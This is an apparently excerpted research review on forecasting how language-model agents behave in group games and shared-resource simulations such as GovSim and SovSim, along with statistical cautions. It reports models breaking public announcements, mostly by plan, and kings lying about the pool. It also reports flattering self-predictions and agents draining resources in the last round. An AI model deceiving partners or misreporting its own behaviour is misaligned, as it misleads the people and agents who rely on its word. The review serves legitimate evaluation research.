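|---|---|---|---|
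| Public goods: pay 0 to 5 tokens into a shared pot | 75, 94 | 80, 96 | 12, 95 |
| Fishing: everyone gets nothing if the total catch is too high | 26, 61 | 46, 85 | 90, 93 |
| Diner's dilemma: order a cheap or expensive dish and split the bill | 3, 100 | 73, 100 | 2, 99 |
| El Farol bar: going pays only if fewer than half go | 51, 62 | 63, 68 | 1, 100 |
| Volunteer's dilemma: someone must give up a reward or all the players lose | 71, 54 | 38, 64 | 34, 91 |
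| Weakest link: the reward depends on the lowest effort | 85, 92 | 100, 100 | 75, 92 |

On average across the 18 cells, the models' announcements matched their moves 51% of the time, and their plans matched their moves 86% of the time. No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the games. Claude always did what it announced in the weakest-link game but went against 62% of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma. Llama went against 10% of its announcements in the fishing game and 99% in the El Farol game. A tester who measured a model's honesty in one of these games would have learned very little about its honesty in the others.

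Shi and colleagues conclude that most breaches were planned, and the share exceeded 90% in the conditions where models broke their announcements most often. They single out GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma as an exception, with 4.5% planned. Their figures include three more cases below half: GPT-5.2 in the El Farol game (32%), Llama in the fishing game (28%) and Claude in the volunteer's dilemma (44%). Most of these exceptions may occur because the best move in the volunteer's dilemma and the El Farol game depends on what the others do, and agents write their plans before seeing any announcements. For GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, the public announcement predicted the model's move better than its plan did.

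A forecaster who knows that a model breaks its announcements still can't tell whether it will cooperate more or less than it announced. In the diner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one, but a lone player who switches from cheap to expensive earns 6.8 and lowers the others' earnings. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke about 97% to 98% of their announcements. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive dish every time and earned 2. The Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish but cooperated by ordering the cheap one, and earned 2.99 on average.

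Honesty can also rise while cooperation falls. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, and Claude went from 100% to 8%. The average payoff equals 5 plus half the average contribution, so we can calculate contributions from it. By the last round, GPT-5.2 was contributing less than 0.1 of its 5 tokens, so it must have been truthfully announcing that it would contribute nothing. Claude's contribution rose from nothing to about 2.1 tokens. Llama's fell from about 2 tokens, the highest in the first round, to 0.4, and it kept breaking nearly all its announcements, so someone who watched only the first round would have misjudged which model would contribute most later.

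One reason for caution about the private plans is that the prompt for the final choice included the model's own plan, which may have influenced the choice as well as predicted it. The prompts also told the agents to maximise their own outcome, so the results are a poor guide to what these models would do without that instruction. Finally, a written plan is generated text, which need not reflect the process that produces the action. In practice, the company can read its own agents' plans if it asks for them, but it will see only the announcements of agents run by another firm.

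A model can also break a promise without showing any sign of it in its reasoning. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put nine models into one-shot versions of the same six games and wrote the models' announcements for them. The models' actions differed from the announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, and most models usually gave no sign in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The result shows that announcements bind models weakly, but because the models hadn't chosen these announcements, it doesn't show how well a model's own announcement predicts its move. The lack of signs in the models' reasoning also suggests that the planned breaches in the repeated games were easy to see partly because the prompt asked for a plan.

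### Announcements in mixed groups

Shi and colleagues also tested mixed groups, in which one or two agents ran on a different model from the rest. In the weakest-link game, Claude never broke an announcement in self-play. Under the same rules, the same model had a deception rate of 60% when it was the only Claude agent in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents and announced first, and 13% when it announced last.

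In the diner's dilemma, a lone Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, who earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. If the other four always order the expensive dish, the fifth player gets 2 for doing the same and −1.8 for ordering the cheap one. On that basis, these averages imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude, compared with 99% in self-play.

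Shi and colleagues explain Llama's losses by arguing that it treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as talk. This doesn't fit Llama's self-play very well, because it still ordered the cheap dish there even though its copies repeatedly announced the expensive one. A simpler account is that Llama started out much more likely than its partners to order the cheap dish and only partly adjusted to them. Either way, a forecast from self-play would have been badly wrong about both Llama's orders and its earnings.

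### Whether better questions would close the gap

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap between what models said and what they did in the earlier personality study might come from bad questions rather than from a lack of preferences. Several of them had worked on that study. They point out that broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with specific behaviour even in people, and that the study's questions and tasks were given in separate conversations.

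The researchers therefore tried questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from attitudes and intentions towards that action. For example, a question might ask whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it is cautious in general. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at .40 across three tasks, close to the .47 typical between people's intentions and behaviour. The most predictive Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only .06 to .07.

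The average of .40 excludes a fourth task, on implicit bias, where models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers. Including it lowers the average to .25. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this reversal because something similar happens in people, but a forecaster who assumed that models would act on their stated intentions would have been wrong.

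The models' answers predicted their behaviour much less well when the researchers moved the task to a new conversation. The correlation fell from .67 to .53 for honesty and from .47 to −.07 for sycophancy. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall. In the sycophancy task, the models' answers stayed fairly similar across conversations while their behaviour changed completely. The obvious explanation is that an answer still in the conversation works as a mild instruction. The private plans in the group games were also still in the prompt, so the same effect probably explains some of their 86% accuracy.

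*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) gives a more basic reason to doubt models' self-reports. Blandfort and Pawar asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the predictions with measured rates across nine evaluations. The predictions correlated with the models' behaviour at .04 when the models saw only a description of each situation, and at .24 when they saw the exact test questions. The correlation was higher when models were shown the same questions but asked what capable AI agents in general would do (.28), and when other models' answers about themselves were averaged (.35). The models seemed to have some knowledge of how AI systems behave but no additional knowledge of themselves.

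Asking a model about itself made the answers more flattering. Where a high rate would be harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. The answers were repeatable, so random noise in the questioning doesn't explain the weak correlations.

The best predictor of a model's behaviour that Blandfort and Pawar found was the average measured behaviour of other models, which correlated at .53 and did not require asking the model anything. This result may not carry over to social dilemmas, because none of the nine evaluations was a group game and an average is least useful where models differ most. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, for example, behaved in almost opposite ways in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas, so their average describes neither model.

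Poor elicitation probably explains part of the gap, then, since specific questions and the option of a neutral answer both help. It doesn't explain the failure across separate conversations, which matters when a company questions a model before deployment and then runs it somewhere else. An answer from a separate conversation is best treated as a guess about AI models in general, and probably a flattering one. The main reason to ask models is that it is cheap, but having them play the games is cheap too. Shi and colleagues estimate that their 2,520 games cost about $1,685 to run, or 67 cents for ten rounds with five players.

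## Forecasting whether a shared resource survives

Two simulations, GovSim and SovSim, give copies of a language model a shared resource to manage for up to twelve rounds. The researchers also tested the models one at a time. These individual tests predicted group outcomes fairly well when all the agents had equal power, but poorly when one agent could take as much as it liked.

### How the simulations run

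*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). In its fishery version, five agents share a lake like the one in the earlier example, with a stock that doubles after each harvest, up to 100 tons. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, from nothing to the whole lake. If the agents ask for more fish than the lake holds, the simulator allocates the fish at random, one ton at a time. After each harvest, the simulator announces each agent's catch, and the agents discuss the results in a group chat and note anything they want to remember. The lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left.

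SovSim, from Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, has four agents and a pool of $120. Each agent can take up to $30 a round, in steps of $3. Whatever remains doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. The agents see a history of earlier rounds but can't talk to each other. An agent's payoff for the round is

payoff = (amount taken)/3 + (amount left in the pool)/4.

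Taking another $3 therefore earns an agent 1 point and lowers all four agents' scores by 0.75 points each. In a single round, an agent maximizing only its own score should take as much as it can.

Both studies report survival time (the number of rounds the stock lasts) and survival rate (the share of runs that reach round twelve). They also report efficiency, which is the group's total take divided by the most it could have taken sustainably, capped at 100%. In GovSim the sustainable total is 50 tons a month for twelve months, or 600 tons. A group that empties the lake in the first month gets 100 tons, for an efficiency of 17%.

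Over-use is harder to compare because each study defines it differently. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, points out that GovSim's measure flags an agent only if it alone takes more than the whole group's sustainable total. Five agents that take 20 tons each would empty the lake, but their over-use score would be zero. Rehm instead counts the rounds in which the group takes too much, while Borah compares each agent's take with an equal share of the sustainable total.

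### Why small differences decide the outcome

In SovSim, the group can take $60 a round from a full pool ($15 per agent), and the remaining $60 will grow back to $120. The table shows what happens if the agents stick to this or depart from it slightly.

| What the agents take | Pool at the start of each round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $15 each | 120, 120, 120, ... | Lasts indefinitely |
| Three take $15, one takes $18 | 120, 114, 102, 78, 30 | Collapses in round 5 |
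| $18 each | 120, 96, 48 | Collapses in round 3 |
| All take $12 and $18 in alternate rounds | 120, 120, 96, 96, 48 | Collapses in round 5 |

The pool collapses even if only one agent takes one step too much each round, because the shortfall doubles along with the stock. If the group takes d dollars more than $60 every round, the pool after n rounds is d × (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2) dollars below its maximum. With d = 3, the shortfall is $6 after the first round, then $18, $42 and $90. If all four agents take $18, the excess is four times as large, but the pool collapses only two rounds sooner.

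In the last row, the agents take $15 on average and the pool still collapses. The pool can't grow past $120, so taking less than $60 from a full pool doesn't build up a reserve to offset a later round in which the agents take too much. A forecaster could therefore predict every agent's average take exactly and still be wrong about survival. Differences between agents within a round do cancel out, so two agents taking $12 and two taking $18 could go on forever. But copies of one model will probably tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

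A group can also save the pool by taking less when it shrinks. If the pool falls to $96 and the agents cut their take to $9 each, they leave $60 and the pool is full again a round later. A test that only measures how much a model would take from a full pool doesn't show whether it would make this cut.

### GovSim's results and its skill tests

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in GovSim, running each five times in each of three scenarios. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Most of the others failed in every run, and many emptied the stock in the first month. All these models are now old, but GovSim remains useful because it compares individual tests with group results.

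The three scenarios use the same arithmetic with different stories: fish in a lake, sheep on a pasture, and factories polluting a river. GPT-4 Turbo survived all five runs of the fishery, none of the pasture and one of the river. Claude 3 Opus survived three runs of the fishery, four of the pasture and none of the river. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it has only one quantity to keep track of, but this doesn't fit Claude's results well, since Claude did slightly better on the pasture. Five runs is a small sample, and a group with a 55% chance of surviving each run would survive all five about one time in twenty. Even so, a forecast of GPT-4 Turbo's pasture results based on its fishery results would have been badly wrong.

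Each model also took four tests of 150 questions on its own. The table shows how closely the scores tracked survival time across models. Piatti and colleagues report R², the share of the variation in survival time explained by a straight-line fit to the scores. Its square root is the correlation.

| What the model had to do | R² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Work out next month's stock from the agents' catches | .69 | .83 |
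| Choose how much to take | .92 | .96 |
| Calculate the most each agent can take sustainably, told that all take the same | .76 | .87 |
| Make the same calculation without being told this | .82 | .91 |

These correlations are far higher than any between human SVO scores and cooperation, partly because so many models failed at everything. A test will produce a high correlation if it separates models that can't manage a lake at all from those that sometimes can, even when it can't rank the competent ones.

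The test that predicted best was also the most similar to the simulation. The model was asked how much it would catch this month in almost the same words as in the simulation, but with varying amounts of fish in the lake, so the test in effect sampled the behaviour it was meant to predict.

The scores were much less useful as estimates of how often a group would survive. GPT-4o chose a sustainable catch in 53% of the fishery questions, but its groups survived every fishery run. Discussion may explain some of the difference, because agents usually agreed on a limit in the chat. When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four models that had done best, over-use rose by 22 percentage points, but survival time fell by only about a month on average, which could have been chance.

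When told that everyone would take the same amount, Llama 3 70B correctly calculated the sustainable limit at least 97% of the time in all three scenarios. Yet it chose a sustainable amount at most 4% of the time, and its groups emptied the stock in the first month of every run. Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. With this addition, Llama's groups survived every run in the fishery and the river but still failed in the pasture. Across the models, the sentence increased survival time by an average of four months.

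The sentence contained no request for the agents to care about each other, so its effect suggests that many groups had failed because the agents weren't thinking ahead rather than because they were selfish. This evidence isn't conclusive, because asking what would happen if everyone did the same is also a familiar moral argument, which may be why the agents showed restraint.

### How newer models do

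Under equal power, SovSim is now easy for most models. Ten of the eleven that Borah tested survived every run, and the exception, o4-mini, survived two out of five. But a group can survive and still leave the pool empty at the end. Groups of Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash each earned exactly 920 points. Four agents taking $15 each earn a combined 80 points a round, or 960 over twelve rounds. They would earn 920 if they did this for eleven rounds and then emptied the pool in the last by taking the maximum of $30 each. The over-use figure for all three models, 8.3%, also matches over-use in one round out of twelve.

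Selfish but far-sighted agents would do this in a round they knew was the last. It counts as a success in SovSim, but the company would not see it as one, because it wants some of its budget left after round ten.

Rehm's fishery follows GovSim's rules but is harder, because each of the five agents also needs 7 units of fish a round and drops out if its catch and savings fall short. The lake can supply 50 units a round, and the agents need only 35 in total. When the agents could talk but not pass binding laws, all five lasted the full twelve rounds in every run with GPT-5.4 Mini, in 60% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in none with Claude Haiku 4.5.

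Mistral Large 3 also scored zero, but for the opposite reason from Haiku. Its groups never took more than the sustainable total, so the lake stayed full, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were left at the end. The others dropped out because they caught too little, showing a restraint that would look admirable in a dictator game.

GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect record depended on the size of the lake. Its agents took almost exactly the 7 units they needed. When Rehm let the lake's capacity shrink from 100 to 65, the sustainable catch fell to 32.5 units a round, and the agents could survive only by saving some of the earlier surplus. GPT-5.4 Mini failed in all five of these runs. Across the eight models, the share of runs in which nobody dropped out fell from 52.5% to 5%.

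Results also depend on how the agents are set up. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of structuring an agent's reasoning in GovSim without communication. Agents that worked out from the shared situation how to divide the stock gained 400 units in total, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict each other's moves.

In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) changed only what the prompt told agents about their relations, such as whether they trusted one another. In groups of three, positive relations gave reliably better results than negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Even telling agents their relations were neutral gave different results from saying nothing about them. Survival rates, like dictator giving, therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

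### When one agent has more power

Borah's main experiment gave one agent more power than the rest, a design that follows a laboratory study of people by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. A "boss" moves last, after seeing what the others took, but can take no more than $30. A "king" also moves last and can take everything that remains. In a fourth version, the king first tells the others how large the pool is, and can lie. Every agent in a group runs on the same model. The table shows the percentage of runs, out of five, that lasted twelve rounds.

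| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
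| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average survival rate falls from 95% under equal power to 65% with a boss, 27% with a king and 13% with a king who can lie. Scores in the equal-power game are almost no help in predicting this drop, because ten models have the same perfect score. The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to cause the drop, since the results barely changed when Borah replaced them with neutral labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

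Six of the models also took individual tests of 50 questions each. In one, the model saw the rules and the size of the pool and had to choose an amount no larger than its share of the sustainable total. Under equal power, accuracy on this test correlated with survival time at .74. Five of the six models tied at twelve rounds, so the correlation depends almost entirely on o4-mini, which had the lowest accuracy (82%) and was the only model whose groups collapsed.

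Individual test results were only weakly linked to group survival when one agent had more power. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in every test question, but its groups collapsed within one or two rounds under a king. In another test, o4-mini always judged correctly whether a king's announcement was true, but its groups lasted little more than a round with a king who could lie. This is partly because a king can destroy the pool however skilled the peasants are. If three peasants take $12 each, $84 remains, and a king who takes $75 of it destroys the pool alone.

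Across the six models, the share of the remaining pool that the king or boss took correlated with survival time at −.93. Borah concludes that the dominant agent's behaviour drives the collapses, which is surely right, but the correlation can't serve as a forecast. Both measures come from the same games, and a king who takes nearly everything ends the game by definition. To forecast survival, a tester would have to put the model in the king's position beforehand and measure how much it takes.

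A dominant agent that takes a large share doesn't always ruin the group. As boss, GPT-5 took about $30 in every round, twice an equal share, but its workers took only about $9 each. The total was about $57, just under the limit, and the pool lasted. Without the cap on the leader, GPT-5's groups collapsed after about four rounds, partly because the peasants took more than their share in most rounds.

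### Why a forecast needs both competence and generosity

The skill tests measure whether a model can work out and choose a sustainable amount. They don't measure how much weight it gives to the other agents' outcomes. A selfish model can pass, because keeping the pool alive also serves its own long-term interest. A generous one can fail. If all five agents take an even fifth of the lake, as a model used to splitting money evenly might, the division is perfectly fair and there are no fish left. In GovSim, Claude 3 Haiku's fishery groups scored 97% on equality of catches and emptied the lake in the first month every time. (Part of that equality may come from the simulator sharing out the fish at random when agents asked for too many.)

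Competence seems to matter under a king as well as under equal power. The king's generosity matters too, but many of the kings weren't serving even their own interests. In one case, GPT-4o-mini, playing the king with $78 left in the pool, took $72 to maximise its payoff. This earned it 25.5 points and ended the game. Taking $18 would have earned only 21 points that round, but it would have left $60 to grow back to $120. If the peasants had kept taking the same amounts, the king would have been better off by the second round and would have earned 252 points over twelve.

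When Borah asked the models to choose between taking the maximum now and a sustainable strategy that paid more over several rounds, all six answered correctly at least 92% of the time, so simple ignorance doesn't explain the king's mistake. The game prompt may have encouraged short-term thinking, since it included a formula for "your payoff this month" before the question of how much to take this month. A model that answers correctly about long-term payoffs in a test may not act on that answer in the game.

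The closest thing to a measure of generosity in SovSim comes from the agents' written reasoning. Two annotators read 360 samples and labelled each as prosocial or individualistic, using categories from SVO research. GPT-4o's reasoning as king was 90% prosocial, and its groups survived. GPT-5's was 80% prosocial as boss but only 25% as king, so a label from one role would have been misleading about the other. Llama 3.3 70B's was prosocial slightly more than half the time as king, yet it took $60 in the first round. These percentages are rough because there were only about ten samples for each model and role. They also describe play that had already happened, since the samples came from the games themselves.

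Neither Borah nor Piatti and colleagues gave the models a separate test of generosity, such as a dictator game or the SVO slider, so we don't know how much such a test would improve a forecast. It should help most when a competent, selfish agent has no reason to preserve the resource. The clearest case is the last round, when that agent will empty the pool and only an agent that cares about the others, or about leaving something behind, will hold back.

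The most useful competence test for the company would ask each agent, in its actual role and with the deployed prompt, how much it would take at several budget levels. Separate questions could cover the final round, when an agent gives something up by holding back. The company can then run the answers through the budget's rules to see how much room for error is left. In SovSim, GPT-4o's groups took about 81% of the sustainable limit under equal power, while GPT-5's took almost exactly the limit until the last round. Both had perfect survival rates. But one agent taking an extra $3 each round would have done no harm in a typical GPT-4o group, and could have destroyed a GPT-5 group's pool by about the fifth round if nobody adjusted.

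## Comparing individual scores with group results

A tester who has scored several models individually and watched groups of each model share a resource can correlate the two sets of numbers, as Piatti and colleagues and Borah did. The correlation can look much stronger than it is, because a few models can produce thousands of observations. Even in a study of 41 models, only one of six game scores predicted teamwork results in a consistent direction.

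### How to run a fair test

The tester should choose the outcome measure before seeing the results. A shared-resource simulation has at least four outcome measures: survival time, survival rate, efficiency and over-use. Comparing three individual scores with all four gives twelve correlations. If the twelve were independent and none of the scores predicted anything, there would be a 46% chance that at least one correlation passed the usual 5% significance test.

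The tester also has to decide what counts as one observation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) recommends deciding this in advance too. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network experiment that records a million data packets in a single run. The run is one unit observed a million times, and counting it as a million units is called pseudoreplication.

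The unit of observation depends on the question. If the company with six agents wants to know how often groups of GPT-4o keep a budget from running out, each run is one observation. If it wants to know whether models with higher test scores do better in groups, each model is one observation. Running GPT-4o another hundred times gives a more precise estimate of its survival rate but doesn't add another model to the comparison.

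A formula in *GYROval* (2026), which presents a test of cultural values in language models, shows how much repeated runs are worth. With n runs per model, we divide the total number of runs by

1 + ρ(n − 1),

where ρ is the share of the variation that lies between models. Suppose six models each have five runs and 90% of the variation is between models. The divisor is 4.6, so the 30 runs carry about as much information as 6.5 independent ones. Even a tester who uses the correct unit can be overconfident when there are few models. *GYROval* puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12% for panels of 11 to 20 models.

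General ability can by itself create a correlation between individual scores and group results. A model that is bad at arithmetic may fail both the individual test and the group game, regardless of how much weight it gives to others. More capable models can also do worse in groups. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, eight models worked in groups where a model lost nothing by helping, and OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The tester should therefore include a separate measure of ability in the analysis, because leaving it out could hide a real link as well as produce a false one.

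Finally, a formula that predicts group results from the score has to be more accurate than a simple forecast that doesn't use the score, when both are tested on models that weren't used to fit the formula. The simple forecast might be the average result of the other models, or a prediction from an ordinary ability benchmark. The test needs new models because any formula fits its own data partly by luck. With six models, even a score made of random numbers explains 20% of the variation in group results on average.

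Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) ran a good example of such a test in *PACE*. They predicted how 14 models would do on four expensive tests of AI agents, using about 100 questions from cheaper tests. They fitted their formula to 13 models, predicted the score of the one left out, and repeated this for each model. The predictions were off by less than 4% on average and put about 85% of pairs of models in the right order. Their baseline, running random samples of tasks from the expensive tests themselves, cost roughly 100 times as much for the same accuracy.

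These were tests of ability, so we can't infer from these figures how well a measure of social preference would predict group results. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) ran the same kind of check, fitting a formula to five models and predicting the sixth, but found that adding a separate set of test questions to ordinary benchmark scores did not reliably improve the predictions.

The tester should leave some settings, as well as some models, out of the data used to fit the formula. A formula fitted only to GovSim's fishery could predict poorly for its pasture, where GPT-4 Turbo's groups failed.

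### What a correlation across six models is worth

In SovSim, accuracy on one individual test correlated with survival time at .74 across six models. A correlation from so few models is very uncertain, and the standard way to calculate the uncertainty is Fisher's method, which LibreTexts' *Correlation* sets out. We can't simply add and subtract a margin of error, because a correlation can't go above 1. Fisher's method first converts it to a scale without that limit:

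z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

For r = .74, Fisher's z is 0.95. The standard error of z is 1/√(N − 3), where N is the number of observations. With six models, this is 1/√3, or 0.577. The 95% interval for z is therefore 0.95 ± 1.96 × 0.577, or −0.18 to 2.08, which corresponds to correlations from −.18 to .97.

The table compares this with the same correlation across 41 models. The middle row shows the result of wrongly counting five runs of each of the six models as 30 independent observations. The last column converts each correlation into the chance of correctly picking the better of two models, as with the human SVO results.

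| Observations | 95% interval | Chance of a correct pick |
|---|---|---|
| 6 models | −.18 to .97 | 44% to 92% |
| 30 runs, counted wrongly | .52 to .87 | 67% to 84% |
| 41 models | .56 to .85 | 69% to 82% |

With only six models, the test could be anywhere from slightly worse than a coin toss to nearly perfect, while results from 41 would clearly show that it is useful. Using the wrong count makes six models look almost as informative as 41.

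Fisher's method also assumes that both scores roughly follow bell curves. In SovSim, five of the six models tied at the maximum survival time, so even the wide interval may understate the uncertainty.

A study needs eight models to distinguish an observed correlation of .74 from zero, but 58 for one of .26, the average correlation between SVO and prosocial behaviour in people. If social preference measures predict behaviour about as well in language models as they do in people, most studies include far too few models to detect the relationship.

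### Forty-one models in games and in scientific teams

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) come much closer to the required size in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open-weight models play six group games, then tested whether the game scores predicted how well teams of the same models did scientific work.

Each game had two groups, usually of five players. Four of the games were versions of the public goods, collective-risk and common-pool resource games, with and without the option to pay to punish other players. The other two were a weakest-link game and an O-Ring game.

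In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort. If all ten players choose 10, each earns 10. If one player chooses 0, that player earns nothing and the other nine lose 10 each.

The O-Ring game takes its name from the small faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Ten workers in two teams draw from a pool of 200 units. Each withdraws up to 10 units, at a cost of one point per unit, and uses them to produce something with their team. The team's output is

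1,000 × (share of the pool left) × (product of its members' withdrawals, each divided by 10).

If both teams produce at least 50, every worker gets 20 points. If everyone withdraws 5 units, each team produces only 23 and nobody gets the reward. If everyone withdraws 6, each team produces 54, and each worker ends up with 14 points after the 6 units are deducted. If everyone withdraws 10, each team produces 500, but the reward is the same, so each worker ends up with only 10 points.

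For the scientific work, four teams of two or three agents analysed a dataset, built a model, evaluated it and wrote a report. The tasks covered ecology, faulty industrial sensors, medical biomarkers and mapping resources. The teams paid for their tokens from one shared budget of $0.50 to $10. GPT-5.4 mini rated each report for completeness, quality and accuracy. The full analysis covered 3,473 conditions, each a combination of model, task, budget and team set-up, normally run five times.

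### The measurement-error model

Random variation between runs makes game scores less reliable and weakens their link with other results. To correct for this, Kumar and colleagues estimated each model's underlying score, giving less weight to noisy averages and pulling them towards the average for all models. They then used these estimates in the equation

outcome = α + β₁θ₁ + … + β₆θ₆ + controls + error,

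where each θ is a model's underlying score in one game and α is a constant. Each β shows how much the outcome differs, on a scale from 0 to 1, between models one standard deviation apart in that game, if everything else in the equation is equal. The controls included the task, the budget, the size of the model and its results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

The correction for noise is probably small. The standard errors ranged from .001 to .35 standard deviations, so a correction based on the game data alone would move even the noisiest score only about a tenth of the way towards the average.

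Prompt wording could change the ranking of models that the forecast depends on. The main analysis used one version of the prompts, after a check found that an alternative wording barely changed average cooperation. That check doesn't rule out a change in ranking, because an average can stay the same while some models become more cooperative and others less.

### Which scores predicted good teamwork

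The table shows the coefficients from the full analysis. A higher score means more effort in the weakest-link game, more units withdrawn in the O-Ring game and more taken in the two common-pool games. Every 95% interval excludes zero except the one for completeness in the ordinary common-pool game.

| Game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-Ring | −.023 | −.162 | −.232 |
| Weakest link | +.019 | −.039 | −.096 |
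| Common pool | −.065 | +.651 | +.043 |
| Common pool with punishment | +.020 | −.520 | +.311 |
| Public goods | −.052 | +.151 | −.268 |
| Collective risk | +.002 | +.013 | −.023 |

Only the O-Ring score has the same sign for all three outcomes. Models that withdrew more units wrote reports that were less accurate, lower in quality and less complete, and the difference in completeness is nearly a quarter of the scale. Models that put more effort into the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but their reports were lower in quality and less complete. A company choosing models by their effort in the weakest-link game would therefore first have to decide whether it cared more about accuracy or completeness.

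The coefficients for the two common-pool games, .65 and −.52, may be large because the games are nearly identical. A model that takes a lot in one probably does so in the other, and when two predictors are correlated, a regression can give them large coefficients that mostly cancel out. A model one standard deviation above average in both games would have a predicted quality only .13 higher. This makes it hard to accept the opposite signs as evidence, as Kumar and colleagues do, that it matters how a model responds to the threat of punishment.

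The predicted differences in accuracy are small, and accuracy was the hardest outcome to measure. A second AI judge's ratings correlated with GPT-5.4 mini's at .88 for quality and .83 for completeness, but only .59 for accuracy.

The main attraction of the games is that they use few tokens. About 20 simulations gave a stable score, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that these take under 1,000 tokens of output in total, though reasoning models write more. One run of the scientific work used between 33,000 and 668,000 tokens, depending on the model, with a median of 164,000. Much of this was text the agents read, and the median output was about 30,000 tokens. If each of the six games takes 1,000 tokens, a full set of scores needs about a fifth of the median output of one scientific run.

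This saving is useful only for models outside the original study, because the researchers had to run the expensive tasks to find the coefficients. The saving therefore depends on whether the formula works for new models.

### How firm the coefficients are

Kumar and colleagues also report a smaller analysis, of 34 models and 1,462 conditions, that did not control for the mathematics test. In it, weakest-link effort predicted better results on all three outcomes. In the larger analysis, which added that control, two of those three coefficients changed sign. The coefficient linking the common-pool game with punishment to completeness also changed, from −.58 in the smaller analysis to +.31 in the larger one. The O-Ring coefficients were negative in both analyses and hardly changed for quality and completeness.

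The main analysis estimates everything at once, so the scientific results can influence the estimated game scores, but a forecaster would have only the games. In another check, the researchers estimated the scores from the games alone, and the share of variation in quality that the equation explained fell from 53% to 41%. They describe the results as stable, and every coefficient kept its sign, but the two largest coefficients for quality shrank from .65 to .42 and from −.52 to −.26.

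The intervals are also probably too narrow. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the game scores vary only between models, since each model has the same scores in all its conditions. Yet their equation has no separate error term for each model. If one model writes unusually good reports for reasons the equation doesn't cover, all its conditions share that advantage, but the analysis treats them as independent evidence.

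The formula for repeated runs gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Each model has about 85 conditions on average, so if just a tenth of the unexplained variation lies between models, the divisor is about 9.4 and the intervals should be about three times as wide. At that width, the O-Ring intervals still exclude zero for all three outcomes, but all three weakest-link intervals include it.

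The conditions are also spread unevenly across models. One small Granite model has 179 of them and Gemma 4 31B has six, so cheap models influence the result far more than the strongest ones. The 41 models also aren't fully independent, because they come from 12 families and some are the same model with and without reasoning. If each family counted as a single observation, the interval for a correlation of .74 would widen from .56–.85 to .29–.92.

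### Whether the link is about social preference

The O-Ring game doesn't measure consideration very well, so its consistent result is weak evidence that considerate models make good teammates. If everyone else withdraws 6 units and one worker withdraws 10, both teams still reach their target and only that worker is worse off, so a purely selfish worker would also stop at 6. Withdrawing more looks like caution, waste or a failure to work out the rules. Kumar and colleagues describe the score in one place as resource conservation, which fits the game, but elsewhere they describe high scorers as withdrawing from joint work. The second description doesn't fit, because a worker who withdraws no units contributes nothing.

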